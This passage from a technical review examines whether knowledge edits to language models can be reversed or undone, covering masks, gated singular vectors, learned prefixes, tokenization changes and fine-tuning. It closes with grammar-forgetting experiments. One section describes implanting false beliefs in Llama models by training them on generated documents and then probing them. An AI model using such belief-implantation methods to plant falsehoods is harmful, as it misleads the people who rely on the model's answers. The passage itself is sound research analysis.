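With AlphaEdit, the best match with the original predictions was 81% in GPT-2 XL, after the researchers removed the 475 strongest components from every edited matrix, and 64% in Llama 3, after they removed the 2,162 strongest. These matrices have at most 1,600 components in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in Llama 3, so they removed nearly a third of the components in the first model and more than half in the second. Little of the old matrices can have been left in Llama 3, yet most of the original predictions returned, so much of the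 support for them must come from weaker components or from weights that the edit didn't change.

MEMIT edits were harder to reverse than ROME edits in Qwen, with a best match of 55%. In Mistral 7B, the best match after MEMIT was 75%.

As with the mask, however, a matching prediction does not always contain a fact. The paper prints 20 randomly chosen examples, and in 11 of them the unedited model's next word is "the", "a" or "for". GPT-J originally continued "Malha, in" with "the state of São", and after the reversal it continued with "the north of the country", which counts as a success because both begin with "the". GPT-2 XL continued "The Evaporators was created in the country of" with "the same name, and" both before the edit and after its reversal. In such cases the reversal removes the edit, but there was no original answer to recover.

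### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Deleting the largest components removes every edit in the matrix, including any that somebody wants to keep. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to reverse only chosen ones. They suspected that two edits can share a component but depend on different entries of its vectors, so they gave every entry its own gate, a number between zero and one:

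ũᵢ = gᵢ ⊙ uᵢ, ṽᵢ = g′ᵢ ⊙ vᵢ

Here gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the gates for the two vectors of component i, and ⊙ again means entry-by-entry multiplication. A gate near one keeps the entry and a gate near zero removes it. The method then rescales each vector to its original length, so shrinking all entries equally has no effect. Only the strongest components get gates, the first 256 for GPT-2 XL.

The original model is not available in this setting, so Jiang and colleagues use a rough substitute for its output. They delete all the gated components from a copy of the edited model, much as Youssef and colleagues did, and train the gates to reproduce that copy's output on rephrased prompts about the chosen facts. Unlike the training of the shared mask, this training doesn't use the original answers. A second training term discourages changes at any token other than the last subject token.

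In one test, they made 100 ROME edits to a single copy of Mistral 7B, using facts from CounterFact, and reversed 50. They compared the gates with deleting all the large components and with using AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts back. The table gives the agreement in next-token predictions, in per cent:

| Version of the model | Chosen edits: agreement with the unedited model | Other edits: agreement with the edited model |
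|---|---|---|
| Edited | 31 | 100 |
| Large components deleted | 84 | 31 |
| Edited back with AlphaEdit | 81 | 94 |
| Gates | 84 | 90 |

The gates were as effective as deleting the components at reversing the chosen edits, while keeping most of the others. But the edited model already agreed with the unedited one on 31% of these rephrased prompts, so the gates raised agreement by 53 percentage points. Editing the facts back worked about equally well here, but with facts from zsRE it preserved fewer of the other edits (77%, against 93% with gates). For CounterFact facts edited with MEMIT, which changes several layers, the gates reached 62% agreement on the chosen edits and 70% on the others.

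Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the gates had reversed the chosen edits or had only corrected the model's answers to the rephrased prompts used to train the gates. They ran the model on the prompts originally used to make the edits. In Mistral, the KL divergence from the unedited model fell from 7.21 to 1.42, and they conclude that the method reverses the edited fact itself.

This seems only partly right. On the rephrased prompts, the divergence after the reversal was 0.10, about a fourteenth as large. Part of the edit evidently still affects the model's output on the exact wording it was made for. The test also measures how far the edit as a whole has disappeared, and a model that gave no clear answer to begin with could also show a low divergence.

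Selective reversal requires knowing which facts someone has edited. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2025), an earlier paper by Youssef and other co-authors, trained classifiers to distinguish edited facts from unedited ones using the model's hidden states or output probabilities. This shows that a model processes an edited fact differently from one it learned in training. It isn't evidence that the original answer survives, because an edit that replaced the answer completely could be just as easy to detect.

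### A prefix that leaves the weights alone

The reversal methods change the weights, so the model that gives the original answer is no longer the edited one. Their success shows that the rest of the network still supports the original answer once the edit's signal is gone or much weaker, but not whether the edited model itself can produce that answer.

*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* tests this with MEMENTO, a method that changes only the input. It places 16 learned vectors in front of the prompt, where the model would normally receive the vectors for 16 tokens. Training keeps the edited model's weights frozen and adjusts the vectors until the model tends to favour the original answers for a set of edited facts, while changing its behaviour on unrelated text as little as possible. A second version searches for a prefix of ordinary text instead.

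The researchers trained each prefix on 1,000 CounterFact facts and tested it on 1,000 others. They used MEMIT, AlphaEdit and three related methods, PRUNE, RECT and CoME. The table shows how often the edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's on the test facts, in per cent, averaged over the five editing methods:

| Model | Learned prefix, same editing method | Learned prefix, different editing method | Text prefix | Shared mask, same editing method |
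|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 78 | 76 | 52 | 79 |
| GPT-J | 79 | 78 | 48 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 83 | 81 | 46 | 67 |

Across all models and editing methods, the learned prefix restored the top prediction for 80.07% of test facts, and the text prefix restored it for 49.0%. The learned prefix did better than the mask in GPT-J and Llama 3, although it did not change the edited weights.

Copying might explain the results for the prefixes that repeated "Apple", but it can't explain these results. The same prefix precedes every prompt, so it can't contain a different original answer for each of the 1,000 test facts. The prefix could still favour answers that are common in the dataset. The paper doesn't report how well a fixed guess, or an arbitrary prefix of the same length, would have done. Testing an arbitrary prefix would be useful because even a single learned vector restored the top prediction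 for 54% to 58% of facts after MEMIT edits.

A prefix trained on edits made with one method worked almost as well on edits made with another, averaging 78.5%, so it doesn't depend on the details of one method. But all five methods compute their keys and new values as MEMIT does and change the same layers of a given model. They differ mainly in how they turn these values into a weight update. Transfer among them is therefore weak evidence about whether the prefix would work on ROME or MEND edits.

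### How the prefix weakens the edit

To see why the prefix works, the researchers measured how strongly the edit acts at the last subject token. The edit adds the vector ΔWk to a layer's output, where ΔW is the change to a matrix and k is the key. With the prefix before the prompt, the total length of these vectors over the edited layers fell by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3. The weights had not changed, so the prefix must have changed the key, as rephrasing a prompt can.

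The edit weakened about as much for facts that the prefix failed to recover as for those it recovered, so weakening the edit isn't enough to bring back the unedited model's prediction.

With the prefix, the logit lens showed the original answer gaining probability in the later layers, at about the same stage as in the unedited model, whereas the answer lost probability there when the prefix was absent. Its final probability with the prefix was higher than in the unedited model, which suggests that the prefix does more than cancel the edit.

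The researchers also ran the edited and unedited versions of each model with the same prefix and compared their hidden states. At the last token of the prompt, the cosine similarity in the final layer was at least 0.987 in all three models. Without the prefix, it was 0.66 to 0.80. The high similarity mostly follows from the first measurement, because the two versions differ only in the edited matrices, and if those matrices add little that is new, the hidden states have to be similar. The researchers note that their analyses don't establish a causal mechanism.

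Even if an edit had completely replaced the value for the usual key, a prefix could avoid the new value by moving the key far enough away. As with rephrasing, recovering the original answer this way shows that the edited model can still produce it, but not that the model computes and overrides it on the ordinary prompt.

### How many recovered predictions are facts

Some of the test facts needed no recovery because the edit had failed. Efficacy ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 depending on the model and method, and averaged 0.93. But failed edits explain little of the result. Even if every failed edit had left the unedited model's prediction in place and counted as a recovery, the learned prefix would still have restored about 79% of the predictions that the edits had changed, and the text prefix about 45%.

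Measuring recovery by the model's top prediction is a bigger problem, as it was for the reversal of ROME edits. When the researchers separately tested how well unedited models recall facts, the reference answer came first in the model's continuation for an average of only 21.1% of prompts without a prefix. If this also holds for the facts in the recovery test, the original answer can account for only about a quarter of the 80% of predictions that matched.

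The same test showed that the prefix is not specific to edits. When the researchers put prefixes trained on edited models before prompts to unedited ones, a language model judge rated 55.1% of the continuations correct, up from 35.8%, a relative improvement of 53.9%. The shared mask, however, usually lowered recall in unedited models.

Part of the improvement seems to come from how the model phrases its answer. Under a stricter measure that requires the continuation to begin with the reference answer, accuracy rose from 21.1% to 50.9%. Many correct continuations without the prefix gave the answer later or in different words, such as "the Boeing Company" for "Boeing", while nearly all of those with the prefix gave it at once. The prefix therefore appears to lead the model to state the requested fact immediately, which would help whether or not the model has been edited.

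But the number of correct answers also rose. The prefix may help the model retrieve facts it had learned but didn't give under the ordinary prompt, or it may improve the model's guesses. The prefix was trained on 1,000 CounterFact facts, and other facts in that dataset often share their relations and answers. Testing the prefix on invented subjects would show how much guessing contributes.

These results are also hard to reconcile with the recovery rates. In Llama 3, the prefix trained on MEMIT edits raised the strict measure in the unedited model from 29.1% to 71.8%, so it must have changed the beginning of at least 42.7% of that model's answers. If the edited model behaved the same way with the prefix, its predictions could match those of the unedited model without the prefix in at most about 57% of cases, but the paper reports 84%.

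The two tests may have used different facts. Or the researchers may also have added the prefix to the unedited model's prompts when they measured recovery, which their definition doesn't rule out. In that case, the 84% would show that the prefix removes most of the difference between the two models, but not that the edited model returns to its original answers. The clearest measure would be how often the edited model states the original answer with the prefix, counting only facts that the unedited model stated correctly without the prefix.

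### The same text in different tokens

*The Tokens Remember*, by some of the same researchers, avoids several of these problems. Its method also leaves the weights unchanged, but it keeps the wording of the prompt and changes only how the text is split into tokens. For example, a name that the model normally receives as two tokens might be split into four shorter ones. The model was not trained on such splits, but it can often still interpret them.

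The tests cover five models, six datasets and six methods of editing or unlearning. On average, 38.6% of the alternative divisions into tokens made the model give its original answer. The researchers used only facts that the model answered correctly with the normal tokens, so a recovered answer is a fact and not a word such as "the". The method is not trained on the original answers, so the answers it recovers must come from the edited model or from guessing based on the prompt.

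The average combines editing with unlearning, so it isn't a rate for edits alone. The unusual tokens probably work by changing the key at the subject, so the results have the same limit as those for the learned prefix. The researchers also included the successful token divisions in later edits. This made the original answers harder to recover but changed more of the model's neighbouring knowledge.

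## How edits and original answers fare under further training

Recovering an original answer with a mask or a learned prefix takes deliberate effort. But developers also train edited models further for reasons unrelated to the edited facts. If an edit only suppresses "Paris", this training might weaken the suppression and bring "Paris" back. Long enough training might instead erase any original knowledge the edit left behind.

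### Fine-tuning an edited model

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, changing up to 10,000 facts at a time. They then fine-tuned the edited models, mostly on eight sets of commonsense questions. They used full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights; LoRA, which freezes the weights and trains small low-rank matrices that are added to them; and DoRA, a variant of LoRA.

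Edits usually became less successful after further training. On zsRE, where an edit succeeds only if the new answer is the model's top prediction, full fine-tuning cut the success rate by an average of 38% of its earlier value, and LoRA and DoRA cut it by 29% to 30%. The drop varied widely between models. Full fine-tuning reduced the success rate by less than 5% in GPT-J but by 74% in Llama 2.

CounterFact says more about the original answer, because its success rate compares the new answer directly with the original one. After 10,000 edits, the new answer was ahead in these percentages of cases:

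| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 94.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 99.2 | 95.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 79.2 | 62.1 | 78.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 92.9 | 53.9 | 21.9 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 87.0 | 70.2 | 48.1 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 87.4 | 37.9 | 48.5 |

Without any edit, the new answer is more probable than the original in about 22% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 20% in Llama 2. If fine-tuning brought the original answers back, the success rate should fall to roughly these values. In the table, it does so only for AlphaEdit in GPT-2 XL after full fine-tuning. In Llama 2, the rate after full fine-tuning was about 48% for both editing methods, and 47% to 48% with only 100 edits. We would expect a rate near 50% if the model no longer favoured either answer, so the training may have damaged the original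 knowledge along with the edits.

The paper also counts how many edits stop working, but these counts are inconsistent with its success rates. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J on zsRE, fine-tuning with LoRA lowered the success rate from 89.8% to 50.0%. At least 44% of the successful edits must have stopped working, yet the paper reports 25.3%. For DoRA, it reports a fall of 66 percentage points but no failed edits. The two measures may use different criteria, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

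### What replaces a lost edit

When an edit stops working, the model may return to its original answer or give a third one. Only a return to the original answer suggests that the original fact survived. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often each outcome occurred, but they print three examples of lost edits:

| Question | Original answer | New answer | Answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
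| Where was "Savdhaan India @ 11" created? | India | Poland | India |
| Where did Laurent Cars work? | Paris | Philadelphia | London |
| Which group does the family Ramalinaceae belong to? | Lamiales | Lecanorales | Ramalinaceae |

The original answer returned only for "Savdhaan India @ 11", and the model could have derived it from the word "India" in the title. According to Cheng and colleagues, a model that loses an edit often gives a more common word of the same kind, such as "London". This shows that the model still links the question to cities, but not that it has kept "Paris". "Paris" could still have ranked second, but the paper doesn't give its rank.

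The success rates also suggest that lost edits are often replaced by a third answer, neither the edited one nor the original. In GPT-J with 10,000 MEMIT edits, LoRA fine-tuning lowered the success rate by 30 percentage points on zsRE but by only 5 on CounterFact. If the original answer had replaced most lost edits, the CounterFact rate should have fallen sharply too. However, the two datasets contain different facts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

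If a model returns to its original answer after further training, it may have relearned that answer from the new training data. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned some models on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, and this usually removed more edits than fine-tuning on the commonsense questions did. They suggest that data rich in knowledge may do more damage to edits. Such data could also reteach the model some of its original answers.

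Facts that a model learned in pretraining seem to survive fine-tuning better than edited facts. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports this for four fine-tuning tasks, and finds that ROME edits are particularly vulnerable when the fine-tuning data has a different format from the edit. An original answer might therefore outlast the edit if it is still stored in unedited weights like any other pretrained fact. Testing this would require measuring how well the replaced answers survive, rather than the model's other knowledge.

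Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) also study the stability of ROME and MEMIT edits in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*. But they undo each edit deliberately, with no unrelated training in between, so their experiments don't show which original answers fine-tuning would bring back.

### Edits that fail with their weights intact

Cheng and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 1,000 edits to CounterFact facts in Llama 2, then fine-tuned only some of the model's layers. The edit success rate fell from 100% to 58% when they trained only the edited layers, and to 60% when they trained only the other layers.

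Training the other layers leaves the edited matrices unchanged, so they still contain the new values. But training earlier layers can change the key, as a learned prefix does, and training later layers can change how the model uses the value.

The paper also reports that training all layers removed fewer edits, leaving a success rate of 90.55%. This surprising result may be a copying error, because the paper gives the same figure for GPT-2 XL after DoRA, and its other results for Llama 2 with 1,000 such edits are 52% after LoRA and 57% after DoRA. Going by the 52% and 57% figures, training all layers removes about as many edits as training only some of them.

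To explain why edits are fragile, the researchers compared how far editing and fine-tuning move the hidden states. Fine-tuning moved them further at every layer, in a direction nearly at right angles to the edit's. Part of the difference in size is unsurprising, because half the test prompts came from the fine-tuning tasks. A change at right angles to the edit doesn't cancel it, so the signal for the new answer could still be present but outweighed, as the signal for the original answer may have been after the edit.

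### Deleting rules from an artificial grammar

It is hard to test whether long training eventually erases the original knowledge that an edit leaves behind, because nobody knows exactly how a large model stores a fact. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using small transformers trained on an artificial grammar whose rules they knew completely.

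The grammar starts with one of 24 symbols and replaces it with a pair of symbols. It then replaces each of those with another pair, and after four levels the sequence has 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol could become any of six pairs, and no two symbols at the same level could become the same pair. For example, if A can become BC or DE, both pairs mean A, so a model that has learned the grammar can treat them as synonyms.

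Luo and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 12.6 million parameters on such sequences for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the remaining pairs. The fine-tuning did not explicitly penalise the deleted pairs.

Before fine-tuning, about half the rules in the model's generated sequences were ones that would be deleted. This share quickly fell to nearly zero, first at the lowest level of the grammar and last at the highest.

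To see whether the model still understood the deleted rules, the researchers took a sequence x made with kept rules and replaced one pair with a deleted synonym, which gave a second sequence Rx. They then compared the model's hidden states for the two:

q = (1/d) E[ĥ(x) · ĥ(Rx)]

Here ĥ is the hidden state after the final normalisation, at the second-to-last token, with each of its d entries standardised. E is the average over many sequences. If the model treats the two pairs as synonyms, q is close to 1. The baseline is the value of q after replacing a symbol with a different one.

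The value of q stayed close to 1 long after the deleted rules had disappeared from the generated sequences. It began to fall towards the baseline only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning steps.

Linear probes gave a similar result. The researchers trained them to identify a symbol from hidden states using only kept pairs, then tested them on deleted pairs, which rules out memorisation. They fitted a probe to the input vectors and to each layer's output, but reported only the highest accuracy. The result therefore shows whether any layer still encoded the symbol in the same way as for kept pairs, but not which layer.

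The model also continued to use this information. When deleted pairs appeared earlier in a sequence, its prediction of a token that followed the kept rules was still almost as good as possible. This ability declined at about the same time as q.

### Why the representations eventually change

Luo and colleagues attribute the quick change in behaviour to the average direction of the weight updates, and the slow change in representations to random variation between updates. They trained with Adam, which changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, η, at each step. After t steps, updates that all point the same way move a weight by about ηt. If their direction varies at random, they partly cancel and move it by about η√t.

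Cutting the learning rate to a third should make a steady change take three times as many steps and a random change nine times as many. Across three learning rates, the number of steps before deleted rules disappeared from the output scaled as expected for a steady change, while the number before their representations were lost scaled as expected for a random one.

In another test, the researchers stopped the training from further lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The representations deteriorated just as quickly, so this continued suppression was not the cause. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the deterioration.

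The researchers also retrained the model on the full grammar. When they started after the deleted rules had disappeared from the output but before the rules' representations had deteriorated, the model relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than a new model learned them. Most of this advantage was gone after the longest fine-tuning. But relearning had already become slower after shorter fine-tuning, when the linear probe's accuracy was still near 100%, so high probe accuracy doesn't mean the old behaviour is still as easy to restore.

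### From grammar rules to facts

The same order of events occurred in a model with 34 million parameters that had learned English and French together. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it on English only, it almost stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about that step. Before then, retraining restored its French almost immediately. By step 1,000, it relearned French almost as slowly as a model that had only learned English. Experiments with English and Turkish gave similar results.

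The researchers also fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python code that used only one style of indentation or string formatting. They found a similar delay "in limited cases". Of the models in the study, these are the closest in size to those used in editing experiments, but they were tested on formatting habits, not facts.

The grammar experiment also differs from a local edit because its fine-tuning only narrowed the choice among associations the model already knew, whereas a ROME edit adds a new one. In a smaller experiment, which is closer to an edit, the researchers replaced all the rules at one level with newly drawn ones. The model first fell back on simpler predictions and then slowly learned the new rules. The researchers note that their measurements, which tracked the new grammar, don't establish whether the old representations were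 completely lost.

Another difference is that the probes measured whether the model could interpret a deleted rule in its input. An edited model would pass the equivalent test if it still understood the word "Paris" in a text, and hardly anyone would doubt that it does. For an original answer to survive, the model must still link the Eiffel Tower to Paris. The relearning experiment is better evidence for this kind of survival because it tests how easily the model can produce the rules again, but its published results come from a single training run.

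The study supports a cautious prediction that the weights that still support "Paris" should deteriorate only through random drift, provided that changing them would not reduce the loss in further training. This may take far longer than a change in behaviour, but the time is hard to estimate. The grammar model was fine-tuned for up to ten times as many steps as it was pretrained, while the bilingual model lost most of its French in a hundredth of its pretraining steps. The same drift would also affect the edit, and Cheng and colleagues show that edits can fail after fairly ordinary fine-tuning.

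### Probes of facts learned from documents

Training on many documents that assume a new fact can change a model more broadly than a local edit. Slocum and colleagues tried to teach Llama 3.3 70B false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They fine-tuned it on 40,000 generated documents about each claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they inserted the claims with AlphaEdit, a local editing method, or stated them in a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation).

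A linear probe was trained to distinguish true statements from false ones, using hidden states from layer 35 and general knowledge questions unrelated to the claims. It was then applied to pairs of statements, one with the original answer and one with the implanted answer. An implanted fact passed only if the probe classified its statement as true and the original one as false.

Facts from documents and system prompts usually passed. The main exceptions were again claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues don't list AlphaEdit among the methods that passed.

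The probe classified the original fact as false when the model was given a system prompt, even though a prompt changes no weights and the fact must still be stored in the model. Document training could therefore produce the same probe result without replacing the original fact.

The researchers then used a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts to separate true from false, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every fact. Such a probe had a good chance of finding any general difference between true facts and implanted falsehoods.

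The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed the most plausible ones implanted from documents, including every claim about events after the model's training data ended. The model had no information that contradicted those claims. The probe also missed three of the five claims about recent events that the training data did cover. These three are more relevant here because the new claims had to compete with something the model could have learned.

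A probe may distinguish a claim from true facts for reasons other than the model rejecting the claim. The researchers found that some of the features a similar probe relied on concerned hypothetical situations, and others concerned how normal or surprising a text was. The generated training documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may partly have detected their style. The original answer may also remain in the model when the probe fails to distinguish a claim from true facts, since the probe tests statements supplied in the prompt and doesn't search the hidden states for a competing answer.

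### Predicting which edits will fail

If original answers remain in a model after an edit, the strongest should be the most likely to return with further training. No published study seems to have tested whether the strength of the original answer in an edited model's hidden states predicts which edits later fail.

The closest result comes from Cheng and colleagues, who compared 20 edits that survived fine-tuning with 20 that did not. The edits that failed had initially moved the hidden states less. This movement measures the strength of the edit rather than that of the original answer. A small movement might mean that much of the original answer remained, or only that the new answer was slightly more probable than the alternatives, so any disturbance could displace it.

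A direct test would rank the original answer against others of its type right after each edit, then fine-tune the model and check whether the rank predicts which edits fail and which of those return to the original answer. The test would have to account for the new answer's initial lead and for how common the new answer is. Cheng and colleagues noticed that edits to frequent words such as "English" tended to last, while edits to rare ones such as "Lecanorales" tended to disappear.
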